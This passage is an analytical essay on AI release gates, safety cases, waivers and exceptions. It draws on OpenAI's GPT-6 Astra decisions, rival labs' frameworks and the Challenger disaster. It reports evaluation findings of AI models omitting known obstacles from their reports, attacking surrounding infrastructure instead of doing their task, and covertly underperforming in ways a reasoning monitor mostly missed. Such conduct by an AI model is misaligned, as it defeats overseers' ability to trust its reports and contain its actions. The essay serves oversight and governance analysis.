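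The tests showed that the model had got worse, and people probably then decided that it had got worse by too much. OpenAI may instead have had an internal threshold. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* says the company had introduced a blocking alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models, but that evaluation governs use by the company's own staff. Either way, the relevant test results were bad, so this is not a case of OpenAI overruling good results on a tester's instinct.

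OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it will give up a launch over behaviour outside its three tracked areas of capability, but outsiders can't tell where it draws the line. A few months earlier it had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a statistically significant decline on a self-harm test. Then on 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. That seems close to one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The new decline may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have thought it less harmful than acting without permission, but without a pass mark outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a consistent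 standard or changed its mind.

### Making the developer argue

A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases became common in industries such as energy and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when people began to doubt that following a list of design rules made developers think hard enough about safety.

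*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and changes that view only if the argument is convincing. The developer has to explain why its test results mean that the risk is acceptable. Good results alone aren't a safety case, and neither is proof that the developer followed its own procedure. The paper sketches what each part of a safety case might contain, but doesn't claim that this would be sufficient for a real model.

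| Part of the safety case | What it contains | Example in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What "safe enough" means | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
| Argument | Claims that together imply the objective | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Support for each claim | A report identifying the risks, test results, outside red teaming |
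| Scope | Where and for how long the argument holds | Public access through an online account, until the model's abilities grow beyond a stated margin |

In the HH launch, the testers had only an impression to set against good A/B results. A safety case would have required somebody to argue in writing that users' approval was evidence of safety, and a reviewer could have rejected that argument without proving that HH was sycophantic.

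On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

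The documentation should cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that, under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further work.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the human checks. Once the training team has written its safety case, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then consider the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The leader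 responsible for the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. A plan should be ready for pausing every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

These guidelines combine a safety case with an expert veto, and they go further than the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. But The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning training, not internal or external deployment. A reviewer can stop a training run under them, but they do not give that reviewer the power to stop a release. In November OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes and said that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, but it did not say that a release requires a safety case.

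### The list of hazards

A safety case usually has to break the claim that a model is safe into smaller claims that people can test. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The model could cause unacceptable harm only through hazards 1 to n.
2. The evidence shows that the risk from each of these hazards is acceptably low.
3. Together, these risks stay within the objective.
4. So the model is safe enough.

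Tests can support step 2, but they provide little support for step 1, the claim that the list of hazards is complete. If the developer has left out a hazard, the conclusion may be false even if all the evidence about the others is sound.

Step 1 is demanding because the objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch permits only a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe per year. Suppose a developer lists ten hazards and shows that each has at most a 1 in 200 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Together they use up half of the permitted risk. The developer still has to show that everything it didn't think of adds less than the other half, or 1 in 20 million. By the rule of three, it would take 60 million years of operation without a catastrophe to establish that from experience with 95 per cent confidence. In practice the developer has to rely on how thoroughly it searched for hazards.

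OpenAI's guidelines include an item on the completeness of residual risks, so the company is aware of the problem. thezvi writes in response to that item that he continues "to worry about the enumeration pattern". He thinks that even a developer who followed all the guidelines would lack an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

In a safety case, the company claims in writing that it has covered every hazard, so someone writing a dissent report can refute the claim with one counterexample. Release thresholds rest on the same assumption, but nobody has to defend it. Dissenters can name only the hazards they can imagine, however, so safety cases help more with harms that somebody in the company has noticed than with harms that nobody has.

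Critics argue that safety cases in other industries give false assurance, because they are very hard to write well and their flaws are hard to spot. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A developer that writes its own case also has an incentive to find it persuasive. OpenAI has begun to bring in outsiders to test particular claims. In a pilot agreed in November 2026, Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

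### Objections to stopping on judgement

False alarms are the most obvious drawback of letting people stop a release. A company can find out how reliable its testers are by having them record their concerns before every launch and checking later what happened. It would learn mainly from the launches that went ahead, because nobody sees what a blocked model would have done.

It might not take very long to learn whether testers' objections predict bad launches. Suppose testers object to eight of 20 launches that go ahead anyway, and five of those eight turn out badly, compared with one of the other 12. If the objections had no predictive value, a split at least that lopsided would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. With four of the eight and two of the 12, it would happen about 14 per cent of the time, and the company would need more launches to be sure. OpenAI could not count launches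 it cancels, like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it would have the least evidence about the most serious warnings.

Meehl's research suggests using such a record to turn testers' judgement into another metric. Each tester could rate their concern from 0 to 10 before seeing the A/B results or talking to colleagues. After enough launches, the company would know how much weight to give the ratings and could set a threshold on them. That would make the process more consistent, but it would also hide the broken legs, because one tester who has seen something terrible barely moves an average of thirty ratings. The company would still need a way for that tester to stop the launch.

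Judgement can also be arbitrary. OpenAI's decisions on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 look inconsistent from outside, and staff who can't predict what will stop a release may conclude that it depends on who is deciding. It would help if whoever stops a release had to write down what they saw, what harm it might cause and what evidence would lift the objection. Colleagues could then compare decisions, and the training team would know what to fix. A tester with a vague but correct suspicion might give up if this took too much work, so it makes sense to allow a short hold on suspicion alone and ask for reasons only to extend it.

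The commercial cost depends on how long the delay lasts. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in a particular month, and it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after that month began. A few weeks can matter when a competitor is ahead, and thezvi thought Anthropic was in a strong position with Opus 5.5. He suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models in return. Stopping a release would cost each developer less if they all did this for each other, but no company can count on its competitors to do so.

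Some vetoes have no effect because nobody dares to use them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, proposed that four groups each have to approve a risky deployment. It argued that this would have prevented the fatal launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because the engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it. It also conceded that such safety procedures work "if you mean it" and are easy to ignore otherwise.

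This objection became more pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle why the three were dismissed, but a tester who believes the letter may keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

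Senior people with a veto have less reason to fear dismissal, but they work less closely with the model and are under more pressure to launch on time. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the reviewers in OpenAI's guidelines, so that the power to stop a model is not concentrated at one level of management. A company can also make some stops automatic, so that nobody needs the courage to order them. 卜 reports that under the guidelines, a training run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A release gate could work similarly, with a tester's written objection holding the launch until a named executive answers it in writing.

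## How a blocked release becomes a recorded exception

People can also override a gate by releasing a model that has failed a requirement. If they record what the model failed, why they released it anyway and who decided, others can examine the decision later. Without such records, even the company may not know how often this happens.

### Overrides, waivers and rule changes

Suppose a company requires its misuse monitor to catch at least 95 per cent of test attacks before any launch, and the monitor for a new model catches 91 per cent.

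An override is any decision against the gate's result. Releasing this model would be an override, and so would holding back a model whose monitor caught 97 per cent of attacks. A waiver is permission to fall short of one requirement in one case, while the requirement still applies to all others. Risk acceptance is a decision by a named person or body to proceed with a known residual risk. It is needed even when a model passes the gate, because a monitor that catches 97 per cent of attacks still misses some, and somebody has to accept that risk. A recorded exception is the document that grants a waiver and states the reasons, the conditions and who accepted the risk.

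The company could instead lower its threshold to 90 per cent. The model would then pass without an exception, and so would a later model with the same result. If the company kept the threshold and granted an exception for this release, the later model would still be blocked.

| What the company does | This model, at 91% | A later model, at 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the rule | Blocked | Blocked |
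| Grants a recorded exception | Released, with a record | Blocked unless someone grants another exception |
| Lowers the threshold to 90% | Passes | Passes |
| Ignores the result | Released, with no record | Depends on who is deciding |

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, advises companies that build AI systems on exceptions and rule changes separately. When a system fails a criterion, AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* recommends that the company assign a strategy to each failure, document the limitations it can't fully address, and hold a stakeholder review. The review should check whether the company's business objectives still support the release, given the residual risks. This ordinary corporate exception procedure is quite loose. It doesn't specify who counts as a stakeholder or who makes the final decision, and a business objective may well support a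 release whose risks fall mostly on other people.

AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* covers changes to the thresholds themselves. Two criteria can conflict. For example, stricter privacy can make a model harder to explain. AWS advises companies to reconsider their thresholds in such cases and record the final values with the reasons. This is sensible if the conflict is real, but AWS does not tell companies to make the change before they see the test results. A team whose model has just failed could therefore cite a conflict, move the threshold and report a pass.

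### From failed criterion to release

AI developers' own exception records are not public. In outline, an exception for the hypothetical monitor would go through six steps:

1. **Failed criterion.** Testers record the requirement, the result and the shortfall of four percentage points.
2. **Request.** The team that wants to launch asks for an exception and states which model and which uses it would cover.
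3. **Justification.** The team explains why the company should launch before fixing the monitor, and estimates the extra harm. If attackers make 2,000 attempts a month, a monitor at 91 per cent misses about 180 of them, compared with 100 at the required 95 per cent.
4. **Conditions.** The company limits the launch and sets a date by which the exception ends. If it admits only half the planned users, and attacks fall in proportion, the monitor misses about 90 a month.
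5. **Signature.** Someone with the authority to do so accepts the remaining risk in writing.
6. **Release.** The model goes out under those conditions, and staff check that the company keeps to them.

The team has to write the justification before the release, because one written afterward can't have influenced the decision. It also has to state the assumptions behind its estimates, which here are that real attacks resemble the test attacks and that the users it admits first are no more dangerous than the rest.

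The signature makes a particular person responsible. It also leaves a record, so that after an accident investigators can find out what the company knew and whether it kept to its conditions. It does not change the risk, because the monitor still misses nine attacks in a hundred. In the example, only the limit on users reduces the expected harm.

Standards bodies differ on whether accepting a risk counts as treating it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, has a broad category of "risk treatment" that includes accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else. They use the narrower term "mitigation" for safety work because neither option reduces harm. A company following the broader usage could truthfully report that it had treated all its risks even if it had merely accepted some of them.

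A record can still reduce risk indirectly, because an executive who has to sign it may ask for better evidence or refuse. But a signed admission that the company knew about a shortfall could later be used against it, which gives staff a reason to keep the document vague. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly treat developers' safety frameworks as a way to hold developers to account, and build the frameworks into reporting requirements. This may strengthen the incentive to be vague.

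### How OpenAI's leaders can go ahead

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the company two ways to release a model that its safety staff would have held back, though it calls neither an exception. In the simpler one, leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

Suppose the group finds a High model's safeguards insufficient. Leadership has the final say, so it can judge them sufficient and deploy the model without breaking the framework's ban on inadequate safeguards. With a numerical threshold, the chief executive would have to admit that the model had failed. When the requirement is a judgement, leadership can dispute that the model failed instead of making an exception.

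If OpenAI's leadership rejected the group's advice, the framework would leave some trace of it. OpenAI promises to document the reports sent to the group, the group's decision and its reasoning, and employees who asked for a summary could notice that the company had not followed that decision. But OpenAI does not specifically promise to record why leadership rejected the advice or to tell the public that it had, and it may redact or summarise its published reasons for a deployment.

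OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still leaves open which decisions the Safety Advisory Group must see. It says that OpenAI's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by a board committee. The stages involve many more decisions than the framework does, including those made during research, so the group understandably wouldn't see all of them.

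### The marginal-risk clause

The second route applies when a competitor has been less careful. If another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the world may already face much of the danger that OpenAI's safeguards are meant to prevent. Under what OpenAI calls marginal risk, it could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and only if it meets three conditions:

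- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

This is a waiver with terms agreed in advance, but it applies to a whole area of capability, so it could cover several models. It is better recorded than a rejection of the group's advice because it is publicly acknowledged.

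The condition about overall risk leaves the most room for argument, because the framework gives no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase. Suppose a rival's model puts the yearly chance of a severe attack at 2 per cent, and OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.3 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards would raise the total from 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. OpenAI could say that the world is barely worse off, while a critic could say that OpenAI had tripled its own contribution.

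The condition about the other developer's safeguards limits this. If two companies both followed the clause, each could loosen its safeguards only while staying more protective than the other, so they couldn't keep undercutting each other. The limit fails against a competitor that has made no such promise, because OpenAI could loosen its safeguards whenever the competitor did and still be slightly more protective.

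In its ordinary assessments of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore help a model pass without OpenAI invoking the marginal-risk clause or acknowledging anything publicly. The framework doesn't explain how the group should separate these ordinary assessments from uses of the clause.

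### Anthropic's change of policy and Google DeepMind's reservation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. In version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. But it could lower those safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent measures. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

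Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Because this changes the rule itself, a model that would have needed an exception under version 2 may need none under version 3. Comparing the number of Anthropic's exceptions before and after February 2026 would therefore be of little help in judging whether the company had become more careful. The change has some merit, since a company that knows it won't stop while its rivals carry on misleads the public by promising to, and Anthropic made the change openly. But competitive pressure is one of the main things a pledge to pause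 is supposed to withstand, and version 3 makes it a reason not to pause.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level becomes generally available only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. But DeepMind described some of the measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not attach conditions such as a public acknowledgement. DeepMind could therefore stop following a protocol because its competitors had never adopted it, and still argue that it had kept to its framework.

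### GPT-6 Astra and the halt clause

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case in which a written rule seemed to require the developer to stop work on a model. Under Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches Critical in any of the three tracked areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later.

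| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements, while a significant number of other workloads stayed on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical, described the safeguards such a model needs, and declared Astra's sufficient for release |
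| 3 September | Began the release |

The release could mean that OpenAI had met the condition in the halt clause, changed the rule or made an exception to it.

OpenAI did not change the rule, because it released Astra under version 2 while the planned revision was still pending. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for models with autonomous hacking abilities. In its own post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote more mildly that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but the update was not a condition of release, so going ahead without it broke no rule. Still, the update would have been the natural place to set out a Critical standard.

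OpenAI has not published an exception either. It did not claim to be using the marginal-risk clause, which would have required a public acknowledgement. In Astra's system card, OpenAI writes that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. That wording suggests the group and leadership agreed, but OpenAI did not publish the recommendation.

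OpenAI's position is therefore that it met the condition. Whether it did depends on what "specified" means. The clause does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, and OpenAI withheld details in the internal report because they could help attackers. The closest public equivalent is the section of *Path to Astra* on the safeguards required for critical capabilities. It says the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing new exploits for hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation.

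These are goals without numbers. For High models, the framework has an appendix of required security practices, from multi-factor authentication to independent audits, and long lists of example safeguards with ways to test them. OpenAI has published no equivalent for Critical models, and the public record doesn't show whether it has one internally.

### Whether development stopped in the meantime

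OpenAI seems to have halted only part of its development while it worked out the standard. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company limited the pause to work that fell short of the stricter controls. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, makes the pause sound complete by reporting on 19 August that Astra workloads remained on hold. OpenAI had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, which *Path to Astra* attributes to the Hugging Face incident.

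Read literally, the clause did not require OpenAI to halt anything in August, because OpenAI had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and the partial pause went further than required. On a more demanding reading, a company that can't rule out Critical should act as if the model were Critical, which is how OpenAI had applied its precautionary rule to biology. OpenAI should then have stopped all development of Astra until the standard existed. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had defined and begun implementing its stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, so some work on Astra may have gone ahead before they were complete.

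OpenAI designated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post. It never publicly had a Critical model without a Critical standard, so the halt clause never visibly applied. That could reflect good planning, but it also means Astra provides no evidence that OpenAI would stop completely if a model reached Critical before its safeguards were ready.

Biology may provide a clearer test. OpenAI rated Astra as High in biology, and none of its four current tests for Critical showed the model reaching that level. The company is still preparing for Critical, and reports that a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders expanded the list of safeguards it is considering. If a model reached Critical in biology before OpenAI had turned that list into a standard, the clause would require a halt, with little room for interpretation.

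### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

An exception record would normally show how far a model fell short. OpenAI says Astra did not fall short, so readers have to compare the published results with the stated goals themselves.

The results on misuse by attackers are fairly strong. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the additional classifiers and monitors that operate in normal use. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them.

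The evidence on unauthorised actions is mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, at least in similar situations.

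The goal, however, was also to detect and contain bad behaviour. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did better in some other tests. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy, for example, such a monitor caught every successful attack.

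Containment also has gaps. The monitor for customers' use of Astra runs while the model works, so the model may do harm before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's API, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the model.

OpenAI answers that it relies mainly on the model being well aligned and treats monitoring as a second layer. A committee could reasonably accept that argument, or reasonably object that the September post called for a second layer able to contain misaligned actions rapidly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that access began with a limited set of organisations. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. OpenAI could have met its own condition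 in good faith and still released a model that a more cautious reviewer would have approved only as an exception.

### The tests of GPT-4 in India

Sometimes a company skips the approval. The clearest reported case involves Microsoft and OpenAI, which had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval.

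Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed to the newspaper that they had included results from an early version of the model. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although the board approved them afterwards. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's confirmation supports its central point.

Keach Hagey, in a Wall Street Journal article drawn from her book *The Optimist* (2025), reported that nobody had told OpenAI's board about the missing approval, and that its independent members found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

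Microsoft overrode the gate without an exception. No published account describes a request, a justification or a named person who accepted the risk before the tests began. The later approval doesn't turn the override into an exception, because Indian users had already been talking to the model by then. The approval could still have been useful if the board had looked into why Microsoft skipped the review, but it could no longer prevent harm from the tests.

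The lapse could be exposed because the two companies had agreed that the safety board should review such models, which set a definite requirement that Microsoft had failed to meet. An employee could describe the problem in one sentence, a journalist could ask about it, and Microsoft could confirm or deny it.

### Warnings that leave no exception

When nobody has written a criterion for a harm, there is no requirement to waive. HH, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, failed no blocking evaluation, so OpenAI needed no waiver to launch it despite its testers' misgivings. Nobody had to record why the A/B results outweighed those misgivings or sign to accept the risk.

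If OpenAI had had a blocking test for sycophancy and HH had failed it, releasing HH would have required an exception or broken a rule. The flattery would have been just as harmful. The only differences would have been the paperwork and a greater chance that someone would stop and think before signing off.

When no criterion covers a harm, the gate doesn't block the model, and the exception log contains no record of anyone's concerns. The number of exceptions is therefore a poor measure of how careful a company is. Suppose one developer has twenty blocking criteria and granted three exceptions last year, while another has four criteria and granted none. The second may still have released more models over its testers' objections. A company could also reduce its exceptions by dropping the criteria its models tend to fail.

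In some cases between these extremes, a company has a measurement but no published threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its worse self-harm score. The release partly resembled a recorded exception, since OpenAI disclosed the score and gave its reasons. But outsiders can't tell whether the model had failed a requirement, and OpenAI published no conditions beyond a promise to investigate.

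A company could make its exception log more complete by including testers' written objections, and the signed replies to them, alongside failed criteria. Suppose a company makes 50 releases a year, of which two fail a blocking test and 15 others draw an objection from a tester. A log of failed criteria alone would have two entries, while one that included objections would have 17.

Many of the extra entries would be false alarms, and executives who had to answer all of them might start signing without reading. The log also couldn't include a harm that no one had noticed. For HH, though, the log would have contained the testers' complaint, the reason for setting it aside and the name of whoever approved the launch.

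## What repeated exceptions do to a rule

When a company grants an exception and nothing bad happens, the exception sets a precedent. The next team whose model misses the same requirement can point to the earlier release and ask for the same treatment. If that release also goes well, the next request is even easier to grant, and in time the company may keep the requirement in writing but stop enforcing it. How much enforcement weakens depends partly on how much staff infer from launches that went well, and people tend to infer too much from them.

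### What a run of clean launches shows

Suppose each launch made under an exception has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a serious accident, and the launches are independent. A company would have about an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of making ten such launches without a serious accident, but the eleventh would still carry a 2 per cent risk. The chance of at least one serious accident would not pass 50 per cent until the 35th launch.

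Ten clean launches are some evidence of safety, but not much. If managers first think the risk per launch is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent, ten clean launches should lower the probability they give the higher figure only from 50 to about 45 per cent. If they have no prior view, they can rule out only risks above about 26 per cent per launch with 95 per cent confidence.

The figure of 2 per cent is close to the real failure record of solid-fuel rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, Richard Feynman noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 such rockets had failed. He thought 1 in 50 a more reasonable figure for mature designs. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. The shuttle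 had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight without losing a crew. That record had a 79 per cent chance if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were, so it was weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates, even though they differed a thousandfold.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that near misses, in which only luck prevents a failure, often make people less cautious. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, narrowly escaped failure or failed. They rated the manager with the narrow escape about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A committee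 that has to write down that probability before granting an exception might therefore write the same number each time and still grow more relaxed about the risk.

### The shuttle's launch constraint

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and the designers had not expected hot gas to touch either.

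The Rogers Commission, which investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, traced how NASA came to accept damage to these rings. The most serious warning came from a flight in April 1985. When engineers took apart one of its nozzle joints that June, they found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches, although NASA's model had predicted at most 0.090. The secondary ring had held, but gas had eroded it too.

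In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on all later flights. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stayed in force until staff had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on a given flight.

Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and did so for six flights in a row. At a hearing, the Rogers Commission went through the entries in the problem report. The entry for the first flight listed the problem as not considered a constraint, and the entries for the next five listed the constraint as lifted. Someone had added by hand that the project manager could lift it. On at least three of those six flights, gas again eroded or got past a ring in a nozzle joint.

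Challenger then flew without any recorded waiver. In December 1985, Marshall had asked Thiokol, which made the boosters, to close long-open problems. Thiokol was still working on a solution to this one, but Brian Russell, one of its engineers, proposed closing it. When the commissioners asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, an entry in the tracking system marked the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was an error and that he had waived the constraint for Challenger as well. But because the system listed the problem as closed, nobody raised it in the preflight review.

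Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, were responsible for the launch. The Rogers Commission found that neither had heard of the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to Aldrich's level. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known of the constraint either, though the company's letters cited the number of the report that contained it.

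Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-ring concern. His claim had some basis, because managers from Marshall and Thiokol had briefed headquarters on the erosion in August 1985. The commissioners thought the briefing was detailed enough to require action before the next flight. However, the managers had ended it by recommending that the shuttle keep flying.

The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but the joint that destroyed Challenger was a field joint, where two booster segments meet. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not constrained both, since the damage to the nozzle joint cast doubt on NASA's analysis of the field joint too. If NASA had enforced the constraint, Challenger would not have launched in January, but engineers might have repaired only the nozzle joint. The waivers are therefore better evidence of how exceptions weaken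 a rule than of what caused the accident.

Feynman found a "gradually decreasing strictness" in NASA's criteria, including those for the shuttle's main engines. NASA originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice that time without failing. It later applied the rule to individual parts. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit, which left no safety margin. Officials also argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke, and by that definition no engine had failed. These were changes to the rule, so they would not have appeared in a log of waivers.

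### Normalisation of deviance

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how she began studying the Challenger disaster as a case of misconduct, because she had read that NASA's managers broke rules to keep to the launch schedule. After years in archives that held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules.

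Vaughan found that engineers went through the same sequence before launch after launch. They discovered damage to the O-rings, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard for how much damage was tolerable, and a successful flight made that standard a precedent. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance: people inside an organisation come to regard as normal what outsiders would see as a departure from its standards.

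Vaughan thinks the commissioners wrongly took "waive" to mean "ignore", whereas at NASA a waiver was a signed document confirming that a problem had gone through an extra review. If she is right, NASA wore down its own standard through its exception procedure, even though it kept proper records.

She gives three reasons why nobody stopped the slide. Each decision built on the last. Tight budgets and schedules made trading safety against cost seem normal to both managers and engineers. The organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was. The lowest level of review involved day-long arguments over thick packages of charts, but these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top level. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that engineers also kept finding remedies that appeared to work, since the shuttle kept coming back.

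Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." The criticism is serious because the risk had not become normal for everybody. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and the forecast was for about 26. Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, a first-person account by one of the engineers, describes how they hurriedly prepared fourteen slides to make the case. Thiokol's managers first supported the engineers' recommendation and then reversed it.

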